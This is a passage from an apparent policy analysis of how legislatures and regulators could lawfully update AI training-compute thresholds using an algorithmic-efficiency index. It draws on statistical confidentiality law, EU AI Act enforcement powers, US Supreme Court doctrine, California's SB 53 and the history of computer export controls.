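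While investigating the St. Regis Paper Company, the Federal Trade Commission demanded the company's own copies of its census returns. In 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission because the law protected the returns held by the Census Bureau but not the company's copies. Congress extended the protection to the copies the following year. A law on training records should cover developers' copies of their returns from the start, but not the underlying logs. If it also protected the logs, a developer could keep evidence from a regulator by sending it to the statisticians.

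The distinction is hard to maintain when there are very few respondents. CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying their members. If one unusually efficient training run determines the index, the published number describes one company, and competitors will probably know which. A legislature could remove some of the doubt by stating that the aggregate may move the threshold but that no individual return may be used in enforcement. Even with that protection, a developer would still have an incentive to misreport in order to influence the aggregate. One developer among five could move an efficiency index this way, whereas one shop among thousands cannot noticeably move a consumer price index.

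### What regulators can demand

A regulator has stronger powers than a statistical agency but gives weaker promises of confidentiality. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That documentation must already include the computational resources used in training. *Article 92* also lets the Commission evaluate models, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code.

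These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 was due to start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

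The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for model weights, the hosting infrastructure and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and assess their information security.

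On paper, this would get a custodian nearly everything in the table above, but the Act limits what the requests can be for. Each request under Article 91 has to state its legal basis, and its purpose must be to assess a provider's compliance or, when the Act's scientific panel asks, to support the panel's own tasks. Those tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk and helping to develop ways of evaluating capabilities. The panel might argue that an efficiency index helps with both, but a quarterly collection from every developer looks different from a targeted request. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission using its powers in a targeted way, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and the changes they made in response.

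The Commission's confidentiality also differs from a statistical agency's. If the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, the accused company has a right to see the evidence. The implementing regulation normally lets a small group of the company's outside lawyers and technical experts examine the documents on the file without redactions, under a duty of secrecy. The file could include a competitor's material, although the Commission may withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. This access is fair to the accused company, but a statistical agency could not offer it. A developer that knows its answers may end up in an enforcement file has good reason to answer each question as narrowly as possible.

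The United States briefly had a narrower duty. Executive Order 14110, the Biden order with the 10^26 threshold, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. It did not specifically require the trial runs or common test scores that an index needs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Bello cites the revocation as an example of governments changing their own rules. A series that has to run for a decade needs a duty that a new president cannot revoke alone, which in practice means a statute.

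### Too few companies to hide in

Even if nobody leaks a return, the published index may reveal what was in it. Statistical agencies check for this with disclosure rules, and a common one is the p% rule. Arrange the companies from largest to smallest and call their contributions x₁, x₂ and so on. The total T is unsafe to publish if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The left side is the remainder after subtracting the two largest companies' contributions from the total. The rule assumes that the second-largest company is best placed to estimate the largest company's contribution, because it can subtract its own from the total. That leaves the largest company's contribution plus the remainder, so the estimate is close when the remainder is small.

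Suppose five developers contribute 60, 35, 3, 1 and 1 to a total of 100, and the agency sets p at 15. The remainder after the two largest contributions is 5, which is less than 15 percent of the largest (9), so the agency cannot publish the total. If it did, the second-largest developer could subtract its own 35 and conclude that the largest contributes at most 65, about 8 percent above the true figure. If the contributions were 50, 25, 12, 8 and 5, the remainder would be 25 against a minimum of 7.5, and the agency could publish the total.

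Some versions of an efficiency index protect confidentiality less well than a simple total does. If the custodian defines the index by the most efficient training run, its value comes from a single developer's return. With a starting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, competitors can infer from an index of 4 that somebody matched the old performance with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An average across developers hides more, but it lags behind the frontier, and changes over time can still expose a company. Suppose the index is the plain average of five developers' gains and rises from 3.0 to 3.4 in a quarter when only one of them reported a new model. Rivals can multiply 0.4 by five and work out that this developer's gain rose by 2.0.

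Agencies can deal with this in several ways, each with a drawback. The custodian could round the index, which makes the threshold less accurate, or publish it late, which leaves the threshold too high while methods improve. It could also ask the dominant companies to consent to publication, as statistical agencies sometimes do. Consent may be more realistic than it sounds, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves that competitors can study. However, neither published the matching compute figures, which would expose their efficiency. Relying on consent would also give the largest developer a veto over the index, so the statute should specify in advance how much disclosure it permits.

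### Checking the records without exposing them

The simplest safeguard is a sworn return. A senior officer signs the figures and is personally liable if they are knowingly false. The custodian can then compare figures that come from different parts of the company. Take a return that reports 400 billion parameters and 29 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives 6 × 400 billion × 29 trillion, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware records offer a second route:

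training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second ran for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, they performed about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a return reporting roughly that total looks sound. If the records show 200 days at the same speed, the total doubles, and the developer would have to explain the difference. Invoices from a cloud provider would give a third figure, from outside the company.

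Such checks would partly meet a demand made in an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter, as summarised by Uuk, argues that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use. However, cross-checks are better at catching false figures than missing ones. If a developer omits an entire training run from its return, the custodian has nothing to compare unless it can also account for how the company used its chips during the rest of the year.

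For the most sensitive records, the custodian could work in a secure enclave, a controlled system that lets approved people analyse data without taking copies away. Statistical agencies already let vetted researchers use confidential business data this way, and check the results before releasing them. An enclave at each developer would be safer than one central store, because a store of every frontier company's trial runs would be a major target for spies. The custodian could run every company's base models on its own secret test text. That would fix the main weakness of OpenAI's record, if the custodian could confirm it was testing the right model. An enclave does not solve the disclosure problem, because the results released from it may still be traceable to one company.

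An audited summary gives up more openness to gain access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

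That arrangement was reasonable for a voluntary assessment, and METR was unusually frank about its limits, but it would be a poor basis for a number with legal force. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion, and the public can't tell whether one would have. If a custodian relied on summaries, it should hear the company's objections but decide on the redactions itself, and let a second team examine the full evidence.

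Re-running the training recipes independently avoids much of this reliance on trust. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. They could not fairly compare losses across different datasets, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, better data produced an efficiency gain of 12.0× and better models a gain of 3.7×. If the two gains multiply without overlapping, the total is about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, well below the usual estimate of 3×.

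Anyone with modest resources can repeat experiments that use 10^19 FLOP, since one A100 at full speed can finish one in about nine hours. But experiments of this size are seven orders of magnitude below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and they cover only methods that developers have published. A custodian with legal powers could obtain unpublished training methods and test them inside an enclave at a larger scale. With 1,000 A100s at full speed, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 37 days, which is practical for a few audits a year but not for every model.

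Patel and Han's result also suggests that developers would most resist questions about their data. If most of the gain comes from data, the custodian has to ask how companies collect and filter their training text. Those methods are trade secrets, and they could also become evidence against a company facing copyright claims. Few developers would answer fully unless the law kept their answers out of court.

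## How a published number can lawfully change a threshold

Full records would make an index more accurate, but only a legislature can give it legal force. The legislature can write the index into a formula, let an agency adjust the threshold by rule, or ask an expert body for recommendations and vote on them. The choice determines how quickly the threshold moves, who exercises judgement, and whom a developer can sue.

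### Formula, rule or recommendation

American merger law already ties a legal threshold to a statistic. Companies must notify the government of many acquisitions above a certain size, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and linked to gross national product (GNP). Each year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the threshold by the change in GNP and announces the new figure, which was $126.4 million in 2025. Neither the FTC nor the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which computes GNP, has to decide whether the threshold should rise.

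An AI law could use the same method, setting its threshold at 10^26 FLOP divided by the latest index. The new threshold could take effect within days of the index's publication, before anyone had time to lobby against it. But GNP is an old statistic with many uses and settled methods, whereas the index's custodian would have to choose tests, link reference methods and decide which models to leave out. Under a formula, those choices would directly change the law.

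If the legislature gives the job to an agency instead, the agency usually has to propose a new threshold, invite comments, answer them and publish a final rule. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took this approach in its 2024 model bill, which included a clause for a new federal agency to update the thresholds. Federal rules often take more than a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold will be about five times too high by the end of an eighteen-month process. But the agency can consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as whether models of a given ability have turned out to be dangerous. Congress can also shorten the procedure, as it did for civil penalties, which federal agencies raise for inflation each year without asking for comments.

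A recommendation leaves the decision with elected politicians, who may ignore it or take a year to act on it. California has chosen this approach.

The routes also differ in who can be sued and when. American courts normally review an agency's action only once it is final and has legal consequences. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to review the Commerce Secretary's census report under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the President still had to act before the count affected any state's seats in Congress. An index used in a formula has immediate consequences, so developers could probably challenge each published value. If the index only informs a rule or a recommendation, they would have to wait and challenge what the agency or legislature does with it.

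| Route | Speed | Who uses judgement | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the statute | Days after publication | The custodian, through the calculation | High at first, then a possible challenge to each value |
| Agency rule | Months to years | The agency, within limits set by law | A possible challenge to each rule |
| Recommendation | A year or more, if ever | The legislature | Low until the law changes |

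### What American judges decide for themselves

Until 2024, American courts gave agencies considerable room to interpret the laws they administered. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine the Supreme Court created in 1984, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The original case was about whether the Environmental Protection Agency could let states treat all the polluting equipment in an industrial grouping as a single "stationary source".

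The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice. Judges now look for the best reading of a law themselves. They can consider the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept it since, but they do not have to follow it.

Suppose Congress tells an agency to lower a threshold as less compute is needed for a given level of "performance", but does not define the word. The agency measures performance by testing finished models. A developer argues that the word means pretraining loss. That definition would leave out the gains from reasoning models, so the choice between the two could change the threshold by a factor of ten. Under Chevron, the agency would probably have won, but now a judge with no particular expertise in the subject would decide what the word means.

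Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly letting the agency write the definition. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that some laws do this. One of its examples exempts companionship workers from parts of wage law, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". With wording like that, a judge still decides how far the agency's authority extends and checks that it reasoned properly, but does not replace its definition with one the judge thinks is better.

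Courts review technical findings more gently, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. An agency's policy choices and most of its factual findings stand unless they are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must consider the important aspects of the problem, explain its choice and avoid contradicting its own evidence. A judge would not recalculate the index to decide whether it should be 3 or 4. But an agency that used Scher's weighted average of 60× a year without explaining why it preferred that to the median of 16× would risk having its decision struck down.

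Confidential records make this explanation harder. In 2008, a federal appeals court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for withholding parts of staff studies it had relied on for a rule about broadband over power lines. Outsiders could not comment properly on evidence they had not seen. A regulator that lowered a threshold because of secret training records would face the same complaint. It would need to publish a substantial summary, or show the records to the challengers' lawyers under a court order, which might break the custodian's promise of confidentiality.

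### Handing power to agencies and private bodies

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which cannot simply hand it to someone else. A law may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. A separate doctrine restricts giving government power to private bodies. Both rules matter for an index because Congress might let an agency change who has to obey the law, and the agency might rely on a research group's calculation.

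The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) dealt with both doctrines in a case about a number. American telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC sets the charge:

contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund ÷ projected revenue of the carriers

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $10 million in covered revenue had to pay $2.52 million. The FCC appointed a private non-profit company to run the fund, and this company adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts and estimates the expenses. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had given the FCC unlimited power to tax and that the FCC had passed this power to the company.

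The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC whom the fund should help, what kinds of services it could pay for, and to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. The challengers said the FCC could redefine the programme as it liked because the law describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service. The majority replied that a law about technology almost has to evolve. The FCC could change which services it funded, but each still had to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

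That is the most useful part of the decision for an index, because it means Congress could let a compute threshold change every quarter as long as the purpose and criteria stayed the same. The comparison is limited, though, because the fund's formula determines how much carriers pay, whereas a threshold determines which developers have duties at all. The Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it grants broader power.

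On the private company, the Court compared two older cases. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The fund's administrator was in the same position as the 1940 boards. It sends its expense estimates to the FCC at least 60 days before the quarter, and the FCC can revise them before setting the charge. After announcing the charge, the FCC has 14 days to change it.

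The challengers objected that the FCC almost always approved the company's projections. The majority thought it was enough that the projections could not take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given". The approval rate might also be high for innocent reasons, since the company may share drafts beforehand and FCC rules leave it few choices.

The administrator's expense estimates take work, but detailed rules determine who qualifies for a subsidy and how much they receive. If those rules are unclear, the administrator must ask the FCC. An efficiency index would leave its custodian many more judgment calls. An agency that relied on a private index should therefore settle the main questions itself, such as whether distilled models count, and leave the research group to produce the estimate. A consortium of AI developers would be a much riskier custodian than an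 independent research group, since it would resemble the coal producers regulating their competitors.

The fund's administrator also has little independence, since the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can reconsider its decisions from scratch. A custodian for the index would need more freedom. The decisive fact for the Court was that the FCC had the final say, so a research group could probably control its own methods and staff if a government agency still had to adopt the result.

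### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Another way to protect a custodian is to make it a government commission whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ruled out this option for federal regulators in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

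On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president, six to three, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions. The majority held that the FTC exercised executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies itself and suing on behalf of the government, and that the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise such power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

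A commission that set compute thresholds would almost certainly fall under the ruling, because every change in the threshold is a binding rule. Congress also could not easily copy the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, but relied on the bank's distinct history.

A body that only measures has a better argument. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and the majority cited an earlier distinction between enforcing the law and exercising powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can be seen as helping Congress legislate. A custodian that only collected data and published an index might fit the second description. It would fit less well if it could fine developers for withholding records, and worse still if its number changed the threshold automatically.

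A 1985 deficit law required the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to review deficit estimates and report the spending cuts needed to meet a target. The president then had to order those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement because the Comptroller General was executing the law by making these judgements, and an official whom Congress could remove was not allowed to do that. An index kept by a congressional office would face the same objection if a formula automatically turned it into a threshold.

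The safest federal arrangement is therefore to separate measurement from legal effect. A custodian calculates the index, and an official whom the president can dismiss decides whether to adopt it. Political pressure would remain, but any refusal to adopt the index would be public. The Congressional Research Service suggests other protections that Congress may still be able to use, such as quorums, supermajority votes and fixed procedures. These can slow down a president who wants a particular result, but they also slow down the agency, which would be a serious drawback for a number that has to change every few months.

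### A clause that might survive

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, identify three obstacles to updating AI definitions. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that agencies will extend the law too far, and agencies may lack the necessary expertise. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a clause stating the law's purpose, a list of data and criteria, regular reviews and a competent body to carry them out. Combined with the court decisions, their advice suggests a federal clause along these lines:

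1. The threshold shall cover models at least as capable as the best methods of 1 January 2027 could produce with 10^26 FLOP.
2. Each quarter, the custodian shall estimate how far better methods have reduced the training compute needed for that capability, counting every stage of training. It shall publish the estimate, its method and its margin of error.
3. Within 30 days, the Secretary shall by order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP divided by the estimate. The Secretary may set another threshold only because of a material error in the estimate or evidence about risk, and shall publish the reasons.
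4. No order may lower the threshold by more than a factor of three in twelve months, or below 10^24 FLOP.
5. "Capability" has the meaning that the Secretary gives it by regulation, on the basis of tests of finished models for the dangers listed in this Act.
6. The threshold in force when a training run begins applies to the resulting model.
7. If a court blocks the Secretary's power to adjust the threshold, the last valid threshold stays in force and the custodian shall send its estimates to Congress for a vote.

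The first paragraph supplies the intelligible principle, and the third gives the final decision to an official who answers to the president. The fifth gives the Secretary the kind of express authority that the Court respected in *Loper Bright*. The sixth lets a developer know its duties before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The last copies a precaution from the 1985 deficit law, whose fallback procedure let Congress vote on the cuts itself after *Bowsher*.

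Suppose the estimate reaches 3, and the Secretary lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer then trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sues. Its best argument is that the people computing the index, not Congress, decided to regulate it. Published estimates of progress differ so widely that the developer could argue that "better methods" has no fixed meaning and that the custodian can produce almost any threshold it likes.

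The government would answer that Congress settled the most important choices. It specified the base date, the compute scale, the stages of training and the kind of testing, and in paragraph 4 it barred the threshold from falling by more than a factor of nine in two years, whatever the estimate. The Supreme Court has accepted much vaguer instructions, including one to set air standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". It has struck down only two laws for lacking an intelligible principle, both in 1935. This clause would probably survive, although the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would have applied a stricter test.

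If methods improve 16× a year, the limit would leave the threshold about 28 times too high after two years. Congress would have to either accept that error or raise the limit and strengthen the developer's case.

The individual orders would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the clause. A developer could claim that the Secretary ignored contrary evidence, relied on secret records or did not respond to a serious criticism of the estimate. If the developer won, the old threshold would stay in force while the Secretary tried again, and methods would keep improving.

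Most of these lawsuits would challenge a lower threshold. A company newly covered by the law can easily show that the change harms it, which is normally required to sue in federal court. Members of the public who want more models covered would find it much harder to show a concrete injury of their own. A Secretary worried about litigation would therefore have a reason to prefer a low index, even if the custodian had no bias.

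### The European Commission's power to amend

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a measure that changes or adds to non-essential parts of an EU law.

Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time.

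"State of the art" could justify moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But if the phrase means the most advanced models of the day, and those models use far more compute than those of 2023, that could justify raising the threshold. An official index would help assess only the first argument. The Commission would still have to say whether the threshold should track a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models, and a company challenging the act would probably focus on that choice. EU judges usually look only for a manifest error when they review a complex technical assessment.

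The number matters somewhat less in Europe than in a law with a strict cut-off. Article 51 only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities (reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so it could cover one unusually efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone.

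EU law is more restrictive about letting another body choose the number. In *Meroni* (1958), which the EU's top court still follows, a steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. Europe's coal and steel authority had let two private bodies run the levy system, including the calculations behind it. The court held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not decisions involving wide discretion, because delegating those decisions would transfer responsibility. It was also concerned that the private bodies did not have to give reasons or publish data as the authority did.

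The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to a power held by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency. The power let ESMA ban short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, its measures were temporary and courts could review them. EU law allowed ESMA to use its expertise to make technical judgements, but only within those limits.

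An EU agency could probably compute an index on similar terms, if the law specified the measure, the reference method and the kinds of models to include. A private group could supply estimates for the Commission to assess. It would be riskier for a delegated act to replace 10^25 with a formula and let an outside body's number change the threshold each quarter. That body would then be making the choices that *Meroni* reserves for the Commission, and Parliament and the Council would lose their chance to object to each change. The Commission can avoid most of these problems by giving the calculation to one of its own departments, such as the AI Office or Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

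A European technical standard could also narrow the custodian's discretion by fixing how to measure compute and ability, but developing one would be slow. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for a separate set of AI standards.

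The Commission has also been slow to act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the figure. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

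The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The Commission has had the legal power to change the threshold throughout, but it appears not to have adopted a new one by early December. Its reluctance is understandable, since an efficiency index would imply a lower threshold, while two of the largest member states have asked for a higher one.

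### California's annual recommendation

California's SB 53 gives the state's Department of Technology a much weaker role. Section 22757.14, which the department reproduces on its page for public input, requires it to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether and how to update three definitions. The most important is "frontier model", currently a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total.

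The department only advises the legislature, which has to pass a bill to change the number. Most California laws take effect in the January after they pass. If legislators acted on the first report in 2027, a new threshold would probably apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped accepting public input. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, a figure that was right when input closed would be nearly six times too high by then.

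The section's target also differs from that of an efficiency index, because the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whatever their ability. An index would help show whether the 10^26 FLOP threshold still covers those models, and McCandlish's statement that several frontier Claude models took less suggests that it does not. But the department could not comply with the law just by dividing 10^26 by the index, because it would also need to know how much compute the most advanced models use.

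In making its recommendations, the department must take five factors into account:

| Factor in section 22757.14 | What it means for an index |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds in federal law and international standards | California should adopt a federal definition if it fits the law's purposes, even if the state's own index differs |
| Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government | The custodian's estimate would be one source among several |
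| Whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them | The threshold should not change in the middle of a training run |
| Simplicity | One published threshold is simple to use, even if the calculation behind it is not |
| External verifiability | People outside the company should be able to check whether the law covers a model |

The section's last factor, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, is the hardest to satisfy. Coverage depends mainly on training compute, which many developers keep secret, and adjusting the threshold would not reveal it. If the threshold also depended on confidential records, outsiders could check neither number. An index built from public data would be easier to verify but less accurate.

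The department is working from public information. It accepted comments through an online form until June 2026 and told people not to include confidential or proprietary material. It also warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name. These were sensible rules for a consultation, but they ruled out the training records that would show how efficient a company's methods are. Section 22757.14 doesn't let the department demand those records.

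An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a stronger system. It would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold by regulation every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The leaders of the two legislative chambers would have appointed the other four.

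Arnold and Bernardo write that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. That appears to be a mistake, since the version that reached the governor included the annual regulations. The bill also kept a separate cost test of $100 million, adjusted for inflation.

The board would have been faster than the present system, because a new threshold would not have needed another vote in the legislature. It would also have given experts a more direct role in the decision. However, the board could not have been fully independent of developers, because a seat was reserved for the AI industry. The same board would also have both judged the evidence and approved its legal effect. *Slaughter* would not have prevented California from protecting the members against dismissal, because the ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution.

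The department's first report will show how much a purely advisory body can do with public evidence. In August 2026, the entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January 2027 deadline but no filed report.

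## Computer export thresholds since the 1990s

The US Commerce Department has repeatedly revised a technical threshold since the early 1990s, whereas California is only beginning to review one every year. Companies need a licence to export computers to certain countries if the machines exceed a set level of performance. As computers improved, officials kept changing that level and eventually had to change how they measured performance too. These controls are the closest precedent for an adjustable compute threshold, though only by analogy, because they limit a machine's speed rather than a total amount of computation.

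### How officials measured performance

The early rules used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, gives the full method. An exporter worked out how many operations a second each processor could perform at its fastest, then adjusted that rate for word length, the number of bits in the numbers the processor handled:

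theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then added up the performance of the processors, discounting all but the first. If each processor had its own memory and fast links to the others, the second through the 32nd were each counted at 75 percent. Thirty-two processors of 100 MTOPS each therefore came to 100 + 31 × 75, or 2,425 MTOPS.

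In 2006 the government replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). For each processor, the exporter calculates

weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines mattered more to national security, and describes the 0.3 as a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared with them. The licensing limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, but an ordinary machine reached it only at 2.5 trillion.

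AI chips have their own measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP). The bureau introduced the name in 2023 for a calculation it had first applied to these chips in 2022:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992. The main limit is 4,800.

The 2006 formula left out operations on short numbers because cheap chips had become good at them, and counting them overstated the scientific ability of some computers by up to a factor of two. Short-number operations later became the most important ones for AI. The A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a formula designed with weapons simulation in mind greatly understates its value for AI. An efficiency index based only on pretraining loss would similarly miss algorithmic progress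 that doesn't show up in that loss.

### Country tiers and revisions

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers by the risk of selling them computers.

| Tier in January 1996 | Examples | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No limit on performance |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Licence needed above 10,000 MTOPS |
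| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence needed above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related use, and above 7,000 for any use |
| 4 | Iran, North Korea, Cuba | The government continued to deny computer technology |

Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years, and they judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses. They wanted limits that would last 18 to 24 months, but the next revision came three and a half years later.

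The table below lists the main revisions published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. For 1996 to 2002, it shows the Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers. That limit applied to all Tier 3 buyers from October 2000, although separate restrictions on weapons-related uses continued.

| Rule published | Main change | Legal authority | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | "Supercomputer" threshold raised from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS | Export Administration Act | Agreement with the other country in the supercomputer regime, Japan |
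| January 1996 | Country tiers, with a Tier 3 limit of 7,000 MTOPS | Emergency powers | Expected wide availability within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Emergency powers | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Emergency powers | Continuing technological advances |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Emergency powers | Better, widely available processors and components |
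| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Export Administration Act, briefly renewed | Wide availability, including through clusters of personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Emergency powers | Rapid technological advances |
| April 2006 | APP replaces CTP, with a limit of 0.75 WT | Emergency powers | CTP could not keep up with computer design |
| October 2022 | New limits for AI chips, based on processing speed and data transfer | Export Control Reform Act | National security |
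| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | Export Control Reform Act | Closing gaps in the 2022 limits |

The emergency powers come from a 1977 law that lets the president regulate trade during a declared national emergency. Presidents used them to keep the export rules in force whenever the Export Administration Act expired. The system therefore operated for years without a settled statute, which is a weak basis for a series that companies need to plan around.

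In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it largely did so. Between August 1999 and March 2002, five rules raised the Tier 3 limit from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The limit grew 27-fold in 31 months, or about 3.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the usual estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress. Some of this was catching up after the long gap, but it shows that a government can change a technical threshold about as quickly as an efficiency index might require.

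Commerce could also put these rules into effect on the day the Federal Register published them, because American law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual public comment procedure. Most AI regulators would not have this exemption.

### The waiting periods Congress imposed

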